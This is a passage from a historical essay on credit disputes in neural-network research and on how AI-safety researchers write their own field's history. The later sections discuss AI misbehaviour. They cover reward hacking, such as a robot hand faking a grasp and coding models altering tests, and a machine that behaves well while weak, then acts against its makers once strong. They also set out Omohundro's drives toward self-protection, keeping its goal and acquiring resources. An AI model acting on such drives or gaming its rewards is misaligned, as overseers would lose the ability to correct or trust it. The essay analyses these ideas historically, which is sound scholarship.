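A query of (1, 0) returns (2, 3), the first value. A query of (0.8, 0.2), which is mostly like the first key, returns a mixture. Its first number is 2 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.8, and its second is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6.

Linear attention gives the same answer without the table. It compares the query with each key by multiplying matching numbers and adding them up, which gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2. It then adds 0.8 of the first value to 0.2 of the second, and the result is again (2.8, 2.6). This works for any number of pairs, because

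(v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q = (k₁·q) v₁ + (k₂·q) v₂ + …

The left side is Schmidhuber's procedure and the right side is linear attention. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) set out this equivalence in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* and used it to find a weakness. A table of fixed size can keep only a limited number of keys separate. If the program stores a new value, (4, 1), under the key (1, 0), it adds the new value to the old one, and a query for that key returns (6, 4). They proposed looking up the old value first and adding only the difference between the new value and the old one, so that the query can return (4, 1).

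The 2017 transformer uses softmax attention instead. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and scales the results so that they add to 1. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 become weights of about 0.65 and 0.35, and the output is about (3.4, 2.3). (The transformer also divides the scores by a constant first.) With scores of 8 and 2, the first value would get more than 99 per cent of the weight. Softmax attention can therefore pick out one earlier word among thousands much better than plain linear attention can.

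This precision requires more computation. The exponential of a score can't be separated into one part for the key and another for the query, so no table of fixed size can compute the result exactly. The transformer has to keep every key and compare each new query with all of them. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons but only doubles the work for fast weights.

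Others had noticed the resemblance before 2021. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Jimmy Ba, Hinton and others showed in 2016 that fast weights from the 1990s were equivalent to attention without the scaling step. In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and others created linear transformers by replacing the softmax in a standard transformer with a linear version to reduce computation.

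In *Munich 1991* (2026), Schmidhuber called his 1991 system "the first kind of Transformer". This label is a conceptual anachronism and is misleading unless he explains which parts match. His system's operation matches linear attention, but a transformer also stacks many layers of attention and processes all the words of a training text at once. In *Five Months in Munich*, a 2026 assessment of his claims, akmaier proposed to revisit 1991 "without erasing the decades that made it scale".

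The origin of the term "attention" is also disputed. Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* points out that the word never appears in the fast-weights paper that Schmidhuber cited as its source, though its absence can't settle who had the idea.

### Four grounds for credit

Hull wrote that in the evolution of ideas "actual connections between ideas are what count", as opposed to logical ones. Butterfield had distrusted resemblances for a similar reason. An equation that turns fast weights into linear attention does not show that the designers of the transformer drew on Schmidhuber's work. They did build on and cite the work of Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, who added softmax attention to a translation program in 2014.

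Hull was talking about how science develops, and people give credit for other reasons too. They may reward whoever published first, whoever had something mathematically equivalent, whoever influenced later work, or whoever made the method succeed. For the two disputes, the answers are roughly these:

| Ground for credit | Backpropagation | Attention in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | Linnainmaa, 1970, if a thesis counts | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014, for softmax attention |
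| Formal equivalence | control theorists, from about 1960, for closely related calculations | Schmidhuber, 1991, for linear attention only |
| Causal influence | Widrow and Hoff, 1960, on the 1986 paper | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio |
| Making it work | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, 2017 |

A different person gets credit for backpropagation in every row. Werbos gets it in none, though he has the best claim to have proposed the method for neural networks first. Opponents can also influence a field. Olazaran argued that Minsky and Papert helped this one in the long run because their book made clear which problem a successor had to solve.

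A historian who wants to explain why neural networks spread in the late 1980s needs the third and fourth rows. Leaving out Linnainmaa would hardly change that explanation, though he belongs in a history of numerical calculation. Formal equivalence is useful to engineers, who can apply what they know about one method to the other. Schlag and colleagues used it to improve linear transformers, and their improvement works whether or not the 1991 paper influenced anyone.

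### The prizes and the charge of plagiarism

Prize committees have mostly rewarded people who made neural networks succeed. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for what TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions* called breakthroughs in neural networks. Schmidhuber had complained in 2015 that the three "heavily cite each other" and "fail to credit the pioneers of the field", according to Analytics India Magazine. Wikipedia's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* reports that LeCun replied that Schmidhuber "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve".

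After Schmidhuber had criticised another of his prizes, Hinton replied on Reddit in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He admitted that the 1986 paper had failed to cite earlier inventors because he and his co-authors did not know about them. He did claim to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which he thought had made it popular. So he agreed with Schmidhuber about the first row of the table and claimed credit under the fourth. Newspapers have been less careful, and Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Weiß er etwas, das wir nicht wissen?* describes Hinton as the man who invented the principle of deep learning.

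In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for "foundational discoveries and inventions" that enable machine learning with neural networks (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, 2025). The prize was mainly for two designs based on statistical physics. Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns as low-energy states, and the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton developed with David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski, learns by making random changes governed by a kind of temperature.

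Olazaran found in 1991, long before the prize, that the Boltzmann machine had encouraged other researchers to look for ways to train multilayer networks. Such influence can be a good reason to give a design credit, even though today's language models do not use Boltzmann machines. A historian looking only for the ancestors of those models' present design might think the prize a strange choice.

Schmidhuber called Hopfield and Hinton's 2024 physics prize "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". Ciavarella's *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence?* reproduces a statement in which he said the two had republished, without citation, methods developed in the 1960s and 1970s by Alexey Ivakhnenko in Ukraine and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Schmidhuber repeated the charge in March 2025 in a comment on Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), which announced a discussion of the prize.

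Ivakhnenko trained networks with many layers in the 1960s, and Amari published a network much like Hopfield's in 1972, so both have strong claims to priority. Plagiarism is a more serious charge, and it requires evidence that later researchers knew of the earlier work and used it. Schmidhuber argued that these researchers also failed to cite that work in their later surveys, by which time they should have known about it. That would be a fault in the surveys, but it can't show where the researchers got their ideas in the 1980s.

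In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus argued for Werbos's priority. He wrote that "good marketing does not imply priority" and compared Hinton to Voltaire, who publicised Newton's discoveries in France. The comparison is fair on priority but a little hard on Hinton, whose group designed and ran the experiments that persuaded people.

Schmidhuber has been open about writing history from the present. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he defined machine learning as "the science of credit assignment", meaning working out which earlier steps led to a result, and compared it to how historians interpret the past in the light of present events. His history begins with the chain rule, which Leibniz wrote about in 1676. Backpropagation depends on the chain rule, but so does much of physics and engineering, and Leibniz's work can't explain why neural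 networks succeeded when they did.

His newest claim concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own ability to improve itself. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, says that his diploma thesis contained the first concrete algorithms for it. The paper came out in September, when AI companies were already discussing the subject constantly. A reader can check whether the thesis was first by comparing it with earlier work, but that comparison wouldn't show whether it influenced what the companies are doing now. Schmidhuber notes that computing was about a hundred million times more expensive in 1987.

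## Histories of AI safety written by its own researchers

Schmidhuber writes the history of a subject in which he also wants credit. Historians call a history written by people who work in the field "practitioner history", and AI safety researchers have written several such histories of their own field. These researchers remember much of what happened because the field is young and small, but they also have a stake in how its history is told.

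In *Science's Imagined Pasts* (2017), Adrian Wilson asked what scientists use history for and pointed out that the history of science itself began as an extension of practitioner history. He and Ashplant had argued in 1988 that historians' questions determine what they select as evidence.

### What a field does with its past

Kuhn had given one answer in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Scientists learn their field from textbooks that cover mainly the parts of old work that led to present theory. This makes earlier scientists seem to have worked on today's problems with today's methods. Newton, for example, wrote that Galileo had discovered how a constant force of gravity makes bodies fall. Galileo had found that the distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, but he rarely mentioned forces when he discussed falling. Students who learn Newton's version will take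 force to be the obvious way to think about falling and won't realise that someone had to introduce the idea.

Wilson thought Kuhn's account was incomplete, because scientists also exaggerate how much has changed. Lavoisier announced his own revolution in chemistry, and Max Planck created the category of "classical" physics as a contrast to his own work. Wilson also drew on Augustine Brannigan's 1981 study of Gregor Mendel. Brannigan found that researchers on hybrids had cited Mendel widely before 1900, contrary to the usual story that he founded genetics in 1866 and was forgotten until biologists rediscovered him in 1900. Mendel had seen hybridisation as an alternative to evolution, but in 1900 William Bateson and others made him the founder of genetics and used his results to support their own account of evolution against a rival one.

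Histories also set out what belongs to a field. Wilson quoted Andrew Cunningham, who noticed that nineteenth-century historians of "biology" or "geology" were making new claims about where one subject ended and the next began. Someone who starts the history of AI safety with Turing places it within computer science, while someone who starts with the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s places it in the history of work and will probably want different experts in charge of it.

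Wilson claimed that every science necessarily constructs "a fanciful genealogy of itself". One of his reasons is that every scientific paper begins with a review in which the authors select and arrange earlier research. But a selective review can still be accurate, so a historian has to read the earlier research to find out whether a particular genealogy is fanciful.

### Four accounts, from 2012 to 2026

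*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) lists new ideas and arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe up to 1993, the year of Vinge's essay. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, posted the timeline on the forum LessWrong. LessWrong's *History of AI risk thought*, a summary of his research, begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might replace people as the dominant beings on Earth. It then covers the science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s.

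Muehlhauser deliberately avoided heroes, writing that the ideas had developed gradually as they passed from mind to mind and had not come from "a Few Great Men". When a reader asked how this history would help people decide what to do now, Muehlhauser answered that it could reduce hero worship and show how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. He had been less successful at avoiding heroes in the previous post of the *AI Risk and Opportunity* series, which covered more recent people. Readers complained that it sounded like a school history textbook, and one thought it premature to raise Yudkowsky to "the pantheon of history".

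The timeline leaves out works that discuss only whether AI is possible, such as Turing's 1950 paper, or when it will arrive. This is sensible for a list of arguments about danger, but such a list can't show how many people considered thinking machines and saw no reason to worry.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) starts much further back, with the growth of human economies since the time of hunter-gatherers. Growth has sped up twice, with farming and with industry, and Bostrom asked whether machine intelligence might speed it up again. He then divided the history of AI since 1956 into alternating periods of hope and despair. He treated neural networks as one method among several, as many researchers had for most of that time.

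Bostrom named the British statistician I. J. Good as possibly the first to set out the essentials of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. He preferred this phrase to "singularity", which he thought had acquired techno-utopian associations. His choice associated the subject with a respectable statistician rather than the Extropians' mailing list. He also wrote that the pioneers of AI had mostly not considered that their work might be risky. He listed exceptions in an endnote, including the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 and Marvin Minsky in 1984, so readers who skip the endnotes will think the worry is newer than it is.

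In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, also starts his history of AI in 1956 and follows it through booms and busts to deep learning. He organised the book around a mistake and its correction. The mistake is what he called the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective as well as it can. Russell found the same model in economics, statistics and control theory. Wiener is one of his heroes because he warned that people might give a machine the wrong purpose. Russell's correction is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from them.

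This is the kind of break with the past that Brannigan and Wilson described. Russell was candid about it, since his own textbook had taught the standard model. But the name "standard model", somewhat like Planck's "classical physics", makes a varied past look like a single position. Economists, for instance, had been trying since the 1930s to work out people's unknown preferences from their choices.

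The memoir *Diary of a Doomer* (2026) covers a much shorter period. Its author entered machine learning to join the boom that began in 2012, and divides the years since by how other researchers reacted to the idea that AI might cause human extinction. At first many mocked it. By 2016, when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, they had become polite but uninterested. Russell is the memoir's hero because he spoke publicly about the danger from 2013, although deep-learning researchers regarded him as a leftover from an older kind of AI.

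The memoir is a vindication narrative, a history arranged to show that certain people were right all along. It dismisses the criticisms of *Superintelligence* as not very good, but describes little of what the critics argued beyond their complaint that the book was philosophy. It suggests that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun played down the risk because their method was finally succeeding and they didn't want to spoil the moment. That may be true, but readers can't judge that without knowing the reasons the three men gave.

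### Good, Turing and Wiener

The passage that made Good a founder of AI safety is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

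In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat complained that writers who use this passage almost always leave out the condition about docility and the opening sentence of Good's paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops just before the condition about docility, though Bostrom did quote the condition.

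Good was therefore arguing for building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He treated control as a condition for getting something people urgently needed. His section on such machines and their value takes up about four of the paper's more than fifty pages, and most of the rest is about how brains store memories and meanings. Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", so historians of deep learning could claim him as a forerunner too. That claim would need qualifying, because he thought the machine would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

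*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a less famous lecture for IBM, is closer to present AI safety. In it, Good said that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He was thus considering what the machines would be trying to do, whereas in the passage from 1965 he asked only that they be docile.

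The lecture also complicates Barrat's account. Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who had written a book about the dangers of AI, dated the idea of the explosion to talks that Good gave in 1962, three years too late. He also found a 1998 biographical note in which Good, writing about himself in the third person, suspected that "survival" in his old opening sentence should be "extinction". By then Good thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat called this a U-turn. Good had become much more pessimistic, but he had already mentioned extermination in 1959, six years before he wrote that survival depended on the machine. Historians can't use the 1998 note as grounds for reading the 1965 paper as a warning.

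Turing wrote much less about danger. In his 1950 paper, he replied to the objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful by saying that it called for consolation more than refutation. In a lecture in Manchester the next year, he predicted that machines would soon outstrip people and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC talk that year, he said that people would feel greatly humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments. He expected this danger within the next thousand years, if it came at all.

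Writers on AI risk can fairly quote Turing as predicting that machines would take control, but he didn't explain why they would or propose any way to prevent it. Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he recalled Turing's article as a discussion of whether a computer could think, and thought it had probably encouraged work on learning machines.

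Wiener's 1960 warning in *Science* is closer to how Russell used it. Wiener wrote that if people use a machine whose operation they can't effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. People who quote this sentence often cut the middle, where Wiener explained that the machine's users couldn't interfere because it would act too fast for them to have the information they needed to stop it in time. He had in mind a program that had learned to beat its designer at checkers, and he feared that similar machines would help decide when to launch a nuclear attack.

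Omohundro's chess robot is hard to stop because it resists. Wiener's warning does not depend on the machine resisting, so it also covers much simpler systems, such as a program that trades shares in thousandths of a second. A historian who presents the two warnings as the same will miss this difference.

Practitioners can be strict about whom they count as a forerunner. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge noted that John von Neumann, one of the most famous mathematicians of the century, had already used the word "singularity", but thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress and not the creation of superhuman intelligence.

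### George Eliot's machines

*AI Doomerism in 1879* (Gross, 2025), a LessWrong post from May 2025, made a larger precursor claim. Gross was surprised by how well a chapter of George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, had anticipated the belief that AI will bring disaster. The narrator, Theophrastus, has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. He imagines later machines that reason, then machines that repair and reproduce themselves, until natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". His friend Trost replies that machines are extensions of the human body and will always depend on people.

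One commenter on Gross's post argued that if a Victorian novelist could foresee the core of the argument, it can't depend much on a technical understanding of deep learning. The commenter suggested that it may come from a feeling that artificial life is bad and biological life is good. Another commenter compared this to saying that the Wright brothers' confidence had no technical basis because Leonardo da Vinci had also believed in flying machines. They added that the old argument gives people a starting estimate of the danger, which they then revise as they learn about real systems.

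The first commenter answered that a Victorian could have shown only that disaster was possible, whereas many people now think it is likely. If their reasons for thinking so were available in 1879, then deep learning is not what convinced them. The other commenter applied the same reasoning to people who feel safe today. Victorians could also have said that machines are tools and tools always obey, so these people have no reasons for feeling safe that Victorians lacked. Trost says something very similar in the chapter.

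The commenter was right that people who defend an old argument with new technical details may not have been persuaded by those details. But the argument's age can't establish that, because it only shows how early someone could have thought of the argument. To learn why people believe it now, a historian has to find out when they changed their minds and what they had just read or seen.

An early forerunner does little to strengthen the argument either. Eliot had no evidence about intelligent machines, so her chapter shows at most that the idea comes easily to people. Muehlhauser hoped to find out whether many people had reached it independently, which would be more impressive. But Eliot named her chapter, "Shadows of the Coming Race", after Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), and Turing took his picture of machine control from Butler. Such fears were also common by Eliot's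 time. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of machines that reproduce, finds growing anxiety about them from the 1840s, before Butler wrote.

It is doubtful whether Eliot held the view. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the chapter as a parody of both speakers. Theophrastus moves too quickly from what machines might do to what must happen, and Trost, whose name is German for "consolation", is just as extravagant in his optimism. At the end, when Trost asks whose premises these are, Theophrastus says that they are flying about in the air like germs and that nobody holds them. An earlier forum post, *Shadows Of The Coming Race (1879)*, had praised the chapter's "prescience" about current debates. Small also calls it prescient, but more about how people would argue over such machines than about the machines themselves.

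The resemblance to later AI-risk writing is also partial. Theophrastus's machines are not conscious and don't resist anyone. People grow feeble because they have nothing left to do, then die out in competition with something fitter. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, does harm because it pursues a goal. Gross's claim is true if it is that someone in 1879 imagined machines replacing humanity, but the chapter does not contain Omohundro's argument about goals.

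### What insiders know

Some evidence exists only in the memories of people who were there. *Diary of a Doomer* describes conference conversations in which the author would say that AI safety meant trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and the other person would say that was cool and start talking about their own research. No published paper records this kind of politeness, so a historian who read only the papers might think that researchers had either attacked the idea or never heard of it. Insiders also know which jokes were serious and what a label such as "good old-fashioned AI" implied about someone.

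The researchers' memories can still be wrong about simple facts. The memoirist had implied in an earlier instalment that Russell began to speak out after *Superintelligence* appeared, then checked and found that Russell had started the year before. A reader of the first version might have credited Bostrom with persuading Russell.

Histories that focus on founders and arguments can also overlook more ordinary causes, such as money. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that rising cryptocurrency prices in 2017 enriched some people who then donated to MIRI, the later name of Muehlhauser's institute. A historian explaining why the field grew at that time may need this fact more than Turing's writings.

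Outsiders have to decide how close to get to the people they write about. The journalist Tom Chivers's 2019 book about Yudkowsky's circle struck some people as too friendly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended Chivers in *Book Review*, replying that he had treated its members as people he might learn from, "rather than as monkeys in a zoo", while challenging them constantly. That is a good defence of the interviews, but the people Chivers interviewed could still influence which questions he thought worth asking.

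The social scientist Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the field from a greater distance in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024). They examined how a community forms around certain beliefs and sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Unlike Muehlhauser, who wanted to know who first had each idea, they asked how people learn which ideas to take seriously and whom to trust. Their subject therefore includes newcomers who read history posts on LessWrong.

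Their approach can explain why an argument spread among certain people without assuming that it was sound. But neither this approach nor an insider's memory of having been right can settle whether it was sound. To understand the strangers at the conferences, a historian would need interviews like those Olazaran conducted in 1989 with both sides of the dispute over neural networks. *Diary of a Doomer* reports that these strangers were polite and changed the subject, but its author admits he or she still doesn't know why.

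## Describing AI-risk writing of 1993–2016 with and without knowledge of later systems

Practitioners who quote Good or Wiener usually choose passages about danger. To judge whether such a quotation is fair, a historian also has to know what sort of machine the writer had in mind. People who wrote about AI risk between 1993 and 2016 were seldom thinking of a neural network that predicts text.

### The machines they imagined

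Many writers expected a program that would rewrite its own code. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, began with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. If intelligence comes from human-written code, a clever enough program could improve that code as a human programmer would. Safety then looks like a design problem. Yudkowsky's book-length proposal of 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the "cognitive architecture" that a benevolent AI would need.

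Other writers described an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected number. For example, an even chance of an outcome worth 10 counts as 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain outcome worth 4. Economists had used this model for decades, and it let people reason about a machine nobody had built.

The most exact description was AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is an idealised learner that considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and AIXI takes the action with the highest weighted average of predicted reward. Suppose only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward for pressing the left button, while the other is 12 bits long and predicts the same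 reward for pressing the right. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so AIXI presses left. No real computer could run AIXI, but people could prove things about it. In an email to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) called it the only AI proposal rigorous enough that its author couldn't dodge criticism by appealing to an unspecified better algorithm.

These were reasonable choices at the time. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through moves and scoring positions with rules that people had largely designed. Neural networks had disappointed many researchers. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* quotes Peter Norvig, who co-wrote Russell's textbook and gave up on neural networks in the 1980s for lack of computing power. Anyone who tied an argument about the distant future to one technique would probably have picked the wrong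 one.

The early writers mentioned neural networks, but usually as one option among several or as a warning. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky asked sarcastically why nobody programmed a chess player by showing winning and losing games to a neural network. He said that people in the 1950s had thought AI might be that simple. DeepMind's AlphaZero did something fairly close in 2017, though it also searched ahead through possible moves and needed thousands of specialised processors that did not exist in 2008.

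### Hibbard's loving machines

Hibbard (2001) set out a plan for safe AI in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics magazine. He worked on scientific visualization at the University of Wisconsin and thought intelligent machines would arrive within about a hundred years.

Hibbard was arguing against Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey laws that forbid them to harm people. He objected that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He compared such laws to expert systems, whose hand-written rules had failed to produce intelligence. Biologists had told him that brains learn because some things, such as food and pain, encourage or discourage behaviour from birth. He therefore wanted to give machines an innate emotion, love for all humans.

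Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned ability into more complex machines, so that human happiness reinforced what those machines had just done and unhappiness discouraged it. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and value that. Hibbard warned against reducing their values to one number, such as average happiness, which a machine might raise by letting unhappy people die. He also thought it very dangerous to give the machines any interests of their own.

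Recognising happiness looked like the most practical part. In 2002, the Los Angeles Times' *A Human Touch for Machines* described a San Diego psychologist whose computers could identify hundreds of ways faces show emotion. A robot in MIT Technology Review's *How to Make a Robot Smile* used a neural network to guess people's expressions and was right 85 per cent of the time.

Hibbard's main opponents in 2001 were people who doubted that machine intelligence was possible, not people who feared his plan. In the draft of his book, *Götterdämmerung*, Hibbard (2001) gave a chapter to three of these doubters, Roger Penrose, John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus. In the column he also answered the programmer Bill Joy, who wanted to ban intelligent machines. Hibbard thought voters would never give up the prospect of wealth without work, but might accept a regulation requiring the machines to love everyone.

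### Yudkowsky's smiling faces

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asked whether a superintelligence built according to Hibbard's plan would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces, which would be much easier to make than happy people.

Yudkowsky explained to Hibbard that the editors had asked him to quote named people. Others had made similar mistakes, he said, but mostly in conversation or in hasty emails, whereas Hibbard had published his. The proposal is therefore famous partly because it was available to quote, so its fame is poor evidence of how many people held the same view.

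Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that a machine can easily tell the two pictures apart, because their pixels differ, but may still classify both as smiles. Suppose it has learned from three pictures of smiles and a collection of frowns, cats, boats and cars. Both "a smiling human face" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit all the examples. The examples contain no molecular smiley faces because the machine can't make any early in its development, and by the time it can, nobody is able to correct it.

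Hibbard (2006) replied that people agree about what counts as human, and that a machine reinforced for agreeing with them would learn the same classifications. In a 2004 paper he had already replaced the hard-wired recogniser with one that keeps learning from people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought the problem would recur, since the machine might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers that said "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard withdrew the hard-wired version but was not sure it would inevitably have failed.

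In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky added a second problem, which arises even if the machine has a perfect concept of a human smile. The machine could please its programmers while it was weak, then wire people's faces into permanent smiles once it was strong. The designer's mistake in this case was to make smiles the goal.

Someone who reads the exchange today will probably think of how developers train language models. In a widely used method, people compare pairs of outputs, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which output they prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its outputs higher scores.

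This later method brings out an ambiguity in the debate. Hibbard's 2001 design also had two parts, a recogniser and a machine that acts, and the recogniser came from "relatively simple machines". The acting machine could therefore distinguish smiley faces from people while the recogniser still rewarded it for making smiley faces, which removes the contradiction Hibbard saw. Neither man put it this way in 2006. Hibbard assumed that the recogniser would be as good as the rest of the machine, and Yudkowsky mostly wrote as though one network did both jobs.

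In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind saw a small version of this problem when they trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgements of short videos. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to grasp the ball.

The modern comparison can also mislead. Hibbard wanted machines to read happiness in people's faces and lives, whereas developers now ask people to rate outputs. Reward models usually give one number, which is close to what he warned against. Yudkowsky's smiley faces appear only after a machine has become too powerful to correct, but reward hacking today often happens during training, for instance when a coding model alters a test instead of fixing the program. A historian who describes the smiley faces only as reward hacking leaves out the delay, which made the scenario a catastrophe.

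### The tank detector

Yudkowsky's chapter also contains a story about the US Army. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. A neural network trained on half of the photographs sorted the other half perfectly. But the Pentagon found that on its own photographs the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

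Yudkowsky used the story to show mathematically that many rules can fit the same labelled examples. If an image has four pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible images and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide them into tanks and non-tanks. After someone has labelled ten of the images, six remain, and 2⁶ = 64 divisions still fit every label. Which one the learner adopts depends on its built-in preference for some rules over others, which researchers call its inductive bias. Real photographs leave far more possibilities open, and the learner may adopt a rule that its designers would never have considered.

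In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky admitted that he had never found the source of the tank story and that it might not be true. It is probably false, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, in which the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the photographs are taken from the ground, the air or a satellite. The weather also varies, and in the version Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told in 1992, the sun was shining on the tanks. They called it a "legend", but Hubert left that word out when he repeated the story in a book that year. *Detecting Tanks*, another search for the source, rejected a promising set of tank photographs because the story was already in print by 1992.

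The legend most likely began with a question at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky by email that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on detecting tanks with a neural network. He had stood up and said that the pictures with tanks were obviously taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one. The essay on the legend suggests that the speakers were Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who worked on such a system at the company Philco-Ford in 1962–63, and that people turned Fredkin's objection into a result as they retold it. Fredkin named no speaker and was relying on a memory half a century old. But Kanal remembered the project as a success that the Army had classified, and his group processed the photographs in a way that removed their overall brightness, so their system could hardly have been sorting them by the weather.

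Hibbard had protested in 2006 that he never proposed to use networks like the Army's. Yudkowsky answered that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if it had learned from the same examples. This answer assumed that the network would learn only from those examples. In the 2010s developers began taking a network that had already learned from a million other photographs and adjusting it with the small set they cared about. Such a network already responds to edges and shapes, and the essay argues that it would be unlikely to rely on brightness. A language model likewise learns from countless descriptions of smiles before anyone rewards it for anything. Yudkowsky accepted that everything depended on inductive bias, but he did not discuss improving that bias by first training on a huge amount of other material.

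The general warning doesn't depend on the legend. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays could also identify the hospital an image came from, and often did worse on images from other hospitals. The essay on the legend reports a similar loss in an older kind of program, whose accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57 to 36 per cent on photographs from a different collection. Unlike the Army's network, which supposedly became useless, these programs only became less accurate.

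The tank story is good evidence of what people in AI told one another about neural networks for decades. But a historian who treats it as an early failure of deep learning would be reporting an event that nobody can show took place. It also isn't an early case of an AI cheating, because the network in the story has no goal and does nothing to raise a score.

### Omohundro's argument step by step

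Omohundro compressed his case into ten minutes in Memphis. It has roughly these steps:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Once it is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software and hardware, because a better algorithm will help it from then on.
3. A careless change could also alter its goal for good, so it will first study itself and state its goal explicitly.
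4. It will often have to weigh one goal against another, and inconsistent choices waste resources. It will therefore turn itself into an agent that maximises expected utility.
5. A different utility function would make it act against its present goals, so it will protect the one it has.
6. It can achieve nothing once someone has turned it off, so it will protect itself.
7. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will acquire them.

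For the fourth step, Omohundro relied on a theorem from economics that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will keep driving in a circle, and if each leg costs $50, every round costs $150. He argued that markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that rivals are exploiting, whereas a self-improving machine would look for all of them.

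In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) allowed exceptions to the drives he described. For example, a machine might add a taste for revenge to its utility function to deter attackers. He also defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he was not claiming that every machine must act on these drives.

Early critics mostly disputed where such reasoning would lead a machine. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mentions Mark Waser, who replied in 2008 that cooperation and trade also help with almost any goal, so intelligent systems would become ethical. In 2018, the blogger for Responsible Intelligent Systems objected to the chess example itself, arguing that a chess program's goal has meaning only for the board positions it searches, which don't include being unplugged. This is right about ordinary chess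 programs, but it doesn't apply to the kind Omohundro described, a robot whose goal concerns the world.

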